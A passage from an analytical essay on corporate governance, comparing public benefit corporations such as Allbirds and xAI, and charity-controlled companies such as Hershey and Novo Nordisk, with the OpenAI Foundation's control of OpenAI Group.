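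The vote took place on 3 June 2026. Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 26,898,660 votes for the charter amendment and 28,038 against, so 99.9% of these votes were in favour. Again, a minority of the shares had most of the votes. In late February the company, now called Smartbird, had about 6.2 million Class A shares and 2.5 million Class B shares (Smartbird, 2026). Class B shares had ten votes each, which gave them about 80% of the total, enough to pass the amendment alone even under a two-thirds rule.

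Shareholders voted 99% in favor of adopting the form at Veeva and of abandoning it at Allbirds, so most investors probably do not feel strongly about it. They seem mainly to have supported what management proposed.

### Whether the form gives directors useful room

Fisch and Solomon argue that PBC status changes little. Stockholders still elect the board, so the company's commitment to its mission is only as strong as their willingness to pay for it. They also read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most too vague to enforce, or even to judge whether managers were keeping to the mission. They would require more specific purposes and put real limits on converting back to an ordinary corporation.

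Delaware has instead loosened its rules. In 2013 an ordinary company needed the holders of 90% of its shares to approve a conversion into a PBC. The state cut this to two-thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020, and also made it easier to leave the form. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter, but only four of Dammann's 19 companies did so for PBC status. Thirteen of the other 15 had supermajority rules protecting other parts of their charters, so their lawyers were evidently familiar with such rules.

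Supporters of the form stress what directors can do while they hold office. *Working Together to Protect*, by The Shareholder Commons, which helped with the 2021 proposals, points out that a PBC's directors can help employees or communities without having to claim that doing so will raise stockholders' returns. Pomerantz's *Shareholder Interests Appear to Remain Front and Center in Public Benefit Corporations* adds that they can reject a high takeover bid for the sake of the public benefit. The MPower ruling of July 2026 has since strengthened that freedom.

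Each side is right about a different stage of the dispute. Suppose a PBC is worth $800 million while it spends heavily on its mission, and would be worth $1 billion if it stopped. A bidder could buy it for $900 million, convert it into an ordinary company and resell it for a $100 million profit. The directors may lawfully refuse the bid, but the stockholders would then lose a 12.5% premium, and at the next election they could choose directors who would accept. Dammann describes such a takeover as an obvious danger for any PBC that gives up substantial profits.

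The law lets directors pursue the company's mission, but this protects the mission only while they remain on the board. Founders with high-vote shares can keep them there longer, though that helps only as long as the founders themselves believe in the mission. Nine of the 19 companies had more than one class of voting stock.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to do significant good for society and the environment. Nevada law also required it to assess its impact yearly and publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after little more than a year, and never delivered an annual report, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

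Ending benefit status is harder in Nevada than in Delaware. A Nevada company must amend its articles, which requires at least a "minimum status vote" (FindLaw, 2025). The statute defines this as two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, including classes that normally have no vote (Nevada Legislature, 2026). Suppose a founder owns 90% of a company's common stock and outside investors own all of its preferred stock. In Delaware, the founder's votes and a cooperative board would usually be enough, but in Nevada, investors with just over a third of the preferred stock could block the change.

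xAI does not appear to have published the result of its vote. If it followed the statute, holders of at least two-thirds of each class agreed, so outside investors with a class of their own must have gone along. They had little financial reason to object. The status existed for the benefit of other people, who had no vote.

The public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC found it in Nevada secretary of state records. In May 2025, both Fortune (2025) and Musk's lawyer, who was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. A listed company would have had to disclose such a change. Allbirds had to send its stockholders a proxy statement and reported the result of the vote the next day. But disclosure does not prevent an exit, and Allbirds' amendment passed easily.

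A month after dropping its public benefit corporation status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused it of violating the Clean Air Act. MediaPost, following CNBC, links the turbines to the change in status. Keeping the status would probably not have prevented the turbines, though the timing looks bad. The directors could have decided that the benefits of AI research outweighed the pollution, and the Clean Air Act applies to the company with or without the status.

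xAI had no outside body that could refuse the change. At OpenAI Group, investors who wanted to remove the mission from the certificate of incorporation would need the written approval of a charity that they do not elect. At xAI, the people who could vote away the mission were the same people who might profit from doing so.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Nevada requires the same two-thirds class votes for a merger that would end a company's benefit status. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, investors with a third of any class could have used that vote to bargain over the mission. By 2026 there was nothing left to protect.

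SpaceX filed publicly in May 2026, planned to begin trading on 12 June according to the Miami Herald, and was trading by August. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's voting power at 85.1%. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, his Class B shares elect a majority of the directors, and he also elects the rest as long as he holds most of the combined vote. If SpaceX became a PBC, Musk would have enough votes to end that status, and the directors who had to approve the change would all depend on him for their seats.

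Public investors in SpaceX therefore have about as little say over the board as those in Anthropic, but no trust or charity chooses any of SpaceX's directors. Some concerns about xAI were financial. According to Bloomberg Law, SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", and did not discuss whether SpaceX should write down the value of what it had bought. SpaceX lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.7 billion, but its filing also disclosed a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month.

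## Hershey and Novo Nordisk as listed companies controlled by charities

Charities controlled large listed companies long before Delaware created the public benefit corporation. A trust for a boarding school controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Both companies have been listed for decades, and both charities have been in public fights over how they used their power.

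### Whether OpenAI would be the first

Hershey is a counterexample to the claim, made by Aguilar and Bracy on behalf of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, that no 501(c)(3) charity has ever listed a company it controls. Milton Hershey, who had no children, gave his stock in the chocolate company to his school's trust in 1918. The gift was worth $60 million, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). The company sold shares to the public in 1927, with the trust in control.

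The coalition's statement might be technically true, because section 501(c)(3) dates from the tax code of 1954. But Congress had exempted charities from income tax well before 1927, so the difference is mostly in the section number. The coalition could more safely say that no charity has done this in recent decades. The Ford Foundation owned most of Ford Motor's equity when the company listed in 1956, but that listing is not a precedent because the foundation's shares had no vote.

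Several other features of an OpenAI listing would be new. The charity would control the company through a special share unrelated to its economic stake. The charity also founded the business and once ran it, whereas Hershey's trust received an existing company. Its mission concerns the company's own product, while the Hershey trust exists to house and educate children, which it could do with money from any business.

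### The trust's stake in Hershey

The trust holds Class B shares, which have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. Hershey's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists about 148.1 million ordinary shares and 54.6 million Class B shares in February 2026. Class B therefore made up 27% of the company's stock and carried 79% of the votes. The Class B shares were worth about $9.1 billion at the June 2025 share price in the same report.

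Ordinary stockholders have slightly more say than OpenAI Group's would, because they elect one-sixth of Hershey's directors on their own. On everything else they are easy to outvote. A stockholder proposal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at The Hershey Company*, asked the company to start publishing ordinary stockholders' votes separately at its 2026 annual meeting. If 90% of ordinary shares opposed a director and all Class B shares supported the same director, the combined result would show about 81% in favor, and nobody could tell from that figure that most outside investors had objected.

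The trust would lose this control if its holding fell below 15% of the company, because all Class B shares would then become ordinary shares. Based on the February 2026 figures, it could sell about 44% of its Class B stock before that happened.

### The attempt to sell Hershey in 2002

By 2002 Hershey stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets. This was risky for the school because a bad year for cocoa or a failed product could lower the value of much of its endowment at once. In December 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling interest.

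Residents and workers in the town of Hershey feared plant closures, former executives joined protests, and the chair of the trustees received death threats. Fisher, who was then running for governor, opposed the sale and asked a state court to block it while the case continued. His lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but argued that nothing required a sale within weeks.

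Fisher argued that the public at large was the real beneficiary of a charitable trust, so the trustees could not use their power to harm the local community. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its specific purpose, which here was the school. Nothing in the trust deed required them to keep the chocolate company or protect its jobs.

On 4 September the judge granted a preliminary injunction, citing the likely loss of jobs and a "symbiotic relationship" between the school, the community and the company. The judge also noted that the trust already earned more than the school spent. The chewing gum maker Wrigley then bid $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. Late on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every offer. The next day an appeals court upheld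 the injunction by four votes to one.

Ten trustees soon left. Pennsylvania also passed a law requiring charitable trustees to consider the effect of their investment decisions on the community. If the attorney general challenges a sale of control, the trustees must now prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss to the trust, or to avoid harming the trust's purpose.

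Fisher's argument should interest OpenAI's investors, because an attorney general who supervises a charity can also affect the value of other shareholders' stock. If the Foundation wanted to sell OpenAI Group to a company that would move jobs out of California, the state's attorney general might object for reasons that had little to do with the Foundation's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

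### What the failed sale cost stockholders

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate how much the news had changed Hershey's value. In an event study, a stock's expected return on a given day is α + β × *R*, where *R* is the market's return and α and β describe the stock's usual relationship to the market, estimated from past prices. The "abnormal" return is the actual return minus the expected return. For example, if a stock normally moves exactly with the market and rises 12% on a day when the market rises 5%, the abnormal return is 7%.

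| Date | News | Closing price before | Closing price after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 July 2002 | Plan to sell becomes public | $62.50 | $78.30 | +25% |
| 4 September 2002 | Court grants the injunction | $75.60 | $72.51 | −4% |
| 18 September 2002 | Trustees' rejection of the bids becomes known | $73.81 | $65.00 | −12% |

The table shows raw prices, but the abnormal returns were similar, at more than 25% when the plan became public and nearly −12% after the trustees abandoned it. Hershey's competitors in chocolate and other foods had no comparable changes on those dates, so industry news is an unlikely explanation. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion. The trust bore about $850 million of that loss, and investors who had no power over the decision bore the other roughly $1.85 billion.

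The study is good evidence that the market valued the chance of a sale, but weaker evidence that the trust had been running Hershey badly. Buyers often pay 20–40% more than the market price even for well-managed companies, because they expect to combine operations or want control. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, or tell whether a different controlling stockholder would have done better than the trust. They reply that the trustees passed up money whatever the reason, which seems right as far as the trust's finances go.

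They also studied only one company, though they ran several checks on whether changes this large could have happened by chance. Their conclusion that blocking the sale made society worse off is harder to accept, because a share price doesn't include what workers and the town would have lost in a sale. They put the trust's cost at $62,000 per Hershey worker, which seems a high price for jobs that were not secure. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closures and a new factory in Mexico.

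### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Much like Hershey's trust, it has a minority of the capital but a majority of the votes, with about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of the votes. Its voting power comes mainly from unlisted A shares, which have ten times the votes of the listed B shares. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares.

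In October 2025 the foundation and the board failed to agree on new directors. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the outgoing chair, Helge Lund, said the board wanted to add particular skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The board called a special stockholders' meeting because the foundation controlled a majority of the votes. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported the result on 14 November, 24 days after the dispute became public. Seven of the eight directors elected by stockholders left, including Lund, and four employee representatives stayed.

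The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, who also chaired the foundation. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* lists Sørensen as not independent. He handed over the chair of Novo Holdings at the same time, which slightly reduced the overlap.

The foundation's reasons were commercial. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. Sørensen told investors that the old board had been too slow to adapt to changes in the American market, where many patients now bought these drugs directly. According to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*, Sørensen planned to stay for two or three years and said this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want".

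The shares fell only slightly when the company announced the change. The small drop could mean that investors were indifferent, or that they were pleased someone was acting but worried about how. The other shareholders could not have changed the outcome, since the foundation would have won by 77% to 23% even if they had all voted against it.

It is too early to judge the new board by its results. In February 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast that sales would fall by 5–13% that year, and its shares dropped sharply. Lower American prices and competition explain most of the expected fall, and the board, then three months old, could have done little about either.

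The dispute shows that a foundation can remove most of a large listed company's board within a month, without a lawsuit and despite the existing chair's objections. The OpenAI Foundation could probably act faster, because it can appoint directors without a public stockholders' meeting. But nine of its 11 directors would be voting on their own seats on OpenAI Group's board.

### Research on Danish industrial foundations

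Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies controlled by foundations, along with the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Researchers call these foundations "industrial foundations". They have no owners themselves, and they usually exist both to look after the company and to give money away.

Most of the evidence suggests that companies controlled by charities do not do badly, though economists might expect them to, since no one at the top gets rich from their success. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

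These comparisons between foundation-owned and other companies don't prove that foundations caused the difference. A founder may be more willing to leave a company to a foundation if it is already profitable and stable. Low turnover among managers can also reflect either patience or a failure to deal with poor managers.

Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) is the study most relevant to OpenAI. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation's board is from the people running its company, and found that companies performed better where the distance was greater. One explanation is that directors who do not manage the business can judge it more like an outside owner would. The OpenAI Foundation would score poorly on this measure because most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The finding is a correlation and concerns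 financial performance, but the same reasoning applies to judging whether a company is neglecting its mission.

### The American limit on foundations' business holdings

The United States has few companies like these, largely because of tax law. In 1969 Congress limited the business holdings of private foundations, which typically get their money from one donor or family. A foundation and its insiders together can usually hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of its "excess business holdings", and another 200% if it still has not sold them by a later deadline. Foundations usually get five years to sell stock they receive as a gift.

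The limit does not apply to most public charities. Hershey's trust is exempt as a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to support another public charity, in this case the school. Klick and Sitkoff note that Congress evidently created the exemption partly for the Hershey trust.

In 2018 Congress added an exception for a private foundation that owns an entire business. People often name it after Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The conditions are strict:

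- the foundation must own all of the company's voting stock, and must not have bought it;
- the company must pay all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from a reasonable reserve;
- major donors to the foundation and their families cannot work for the company or help run it;
- most of the foundation's directors must not be directors or officers of the company.

OpenAI could not use this exception. The Foundation holds only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's equity, other investors' stock carries some voting rights, and only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the company's board. The exception would also be useless for a listing, because no company with publicly traded voting stock could meet the first condition.

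### How the OpenAI Foundation is classified

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, and Aprill concluded that the recapitalization had not changed this. The Foundation claims this status on its 2024 tax return based on its sources of support. A charity generally qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, government or other public charities. The Foundation reported 86.75%, down from 98.78% a year earlier.

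That percentage looks very safe, but the sums involved are tiny for a charity with holdings worth close to $200 billion. Total support from 2020 to 2024 was about $8.9 million, of which $7.7 million was public support and $1.2 million was investment income. If public support stayed at $7.7 million, the charity would fail the one-third test once total support exceeded $23.1 million, so investment income could rise only to about $15.4 million over five years.

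Profits from selling shares do not count as support in this test, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars of stock without affecting the percentage. Interest on the proceeds does count, so if the Foundation sold $1 billion of shares and kept the money in Treasury bills at 4% for a year, the $40 million of interest would bring its public support below a third. A dividend from OpenAI Group would have the same effect. Nearly two-thirds of the public support came in 2023, which will drop out of the five-year period in 2028.

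The Foundation can manage this by spending the proceeds of a sale quickly or seeking more donations, though a gift from one person counts only up to 2% of total support. A charity can also qualify with as little as 10% public support if it shows that it keeps trying to attract more and operates like a public institution. A charity that passes the test one year keeps its status for the following year. Reclassification therefore looks unlikely in the near future, but the Foundation will need to manage its status more carefully than the 87% figure suggests.

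If the Foundation became a private foundation, the limit on business holdings would threaten its control of OpenAI Group. It would also have to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, a requirement it currently avoids, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. On assets of $200 billion, that is $10 billion a year, so the $25 billion it has already committed would cover two and a half years. Much of the money would have to come from regularly selling shares, and stockholders would face those sales as well as uncertainty about who would control the company.

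### How these controllers differ from the OpenAI Foundation

| | Hershey | Novo Nordisk | OpenAI Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's votes | About 79% | About 77% | A majority for directors, through Class N |
| Controller's equity | About 27% | About 28% | 26% in October 2025 |
| Equity it must keep to stay in control | 15% | Its A shares, about 24% | None |
| Direct power to halt a product | No | No | Yes |

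The OpenAI Foundation has an economic stake nearly the same size as those of Hershey's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation, but unlike them, it does not have to keep a large stake to stay in control.

This makes it easier for the OpenAI Foundation to protect its endowment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that EyesOnOpenAI wants the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Hershey's trustees sought a sale because they had the same worry about their own holding, but they could not diversify fully without giving up control of the company. The OpenAI Foundation could diversify fully and keep control, but investors would then no longer be reassured that it shares their losses.

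The older controllers also have little reason to want less profit from their companies. Hershey's dividends pay for a school, and Novo Nordisk's pay for research grants. Both controllers may be cautious or slow, but they usually disagree with other stockholders about how to protect the company's value or whether to sell. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the company's board because it wanted better commercial results.

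Neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk has a safety committee like OpenAI's, which has the right to halt a model. Not For Private Gain describes that right as a critical responsibility that the nonprofit kept in the restructuring. If a Novo Nordisk drug turned out to be dangerous, the company or a medicines regulator would withdraw it. The foundation could press the board or replace it, but it has no separate right to stop sales.

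The people in charge also have different duties. Suppose Hershey's trustees pushed the company to abandon a legal, profitable ingredient to protect public health, at a cost of $1 billion. The school would lose about $270 million, and the trustees would have to explain how that served its pupils. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors halted a dangerous model at the same cost, the Foundation would lose about as much, but the directors would be doing what its mission requires.
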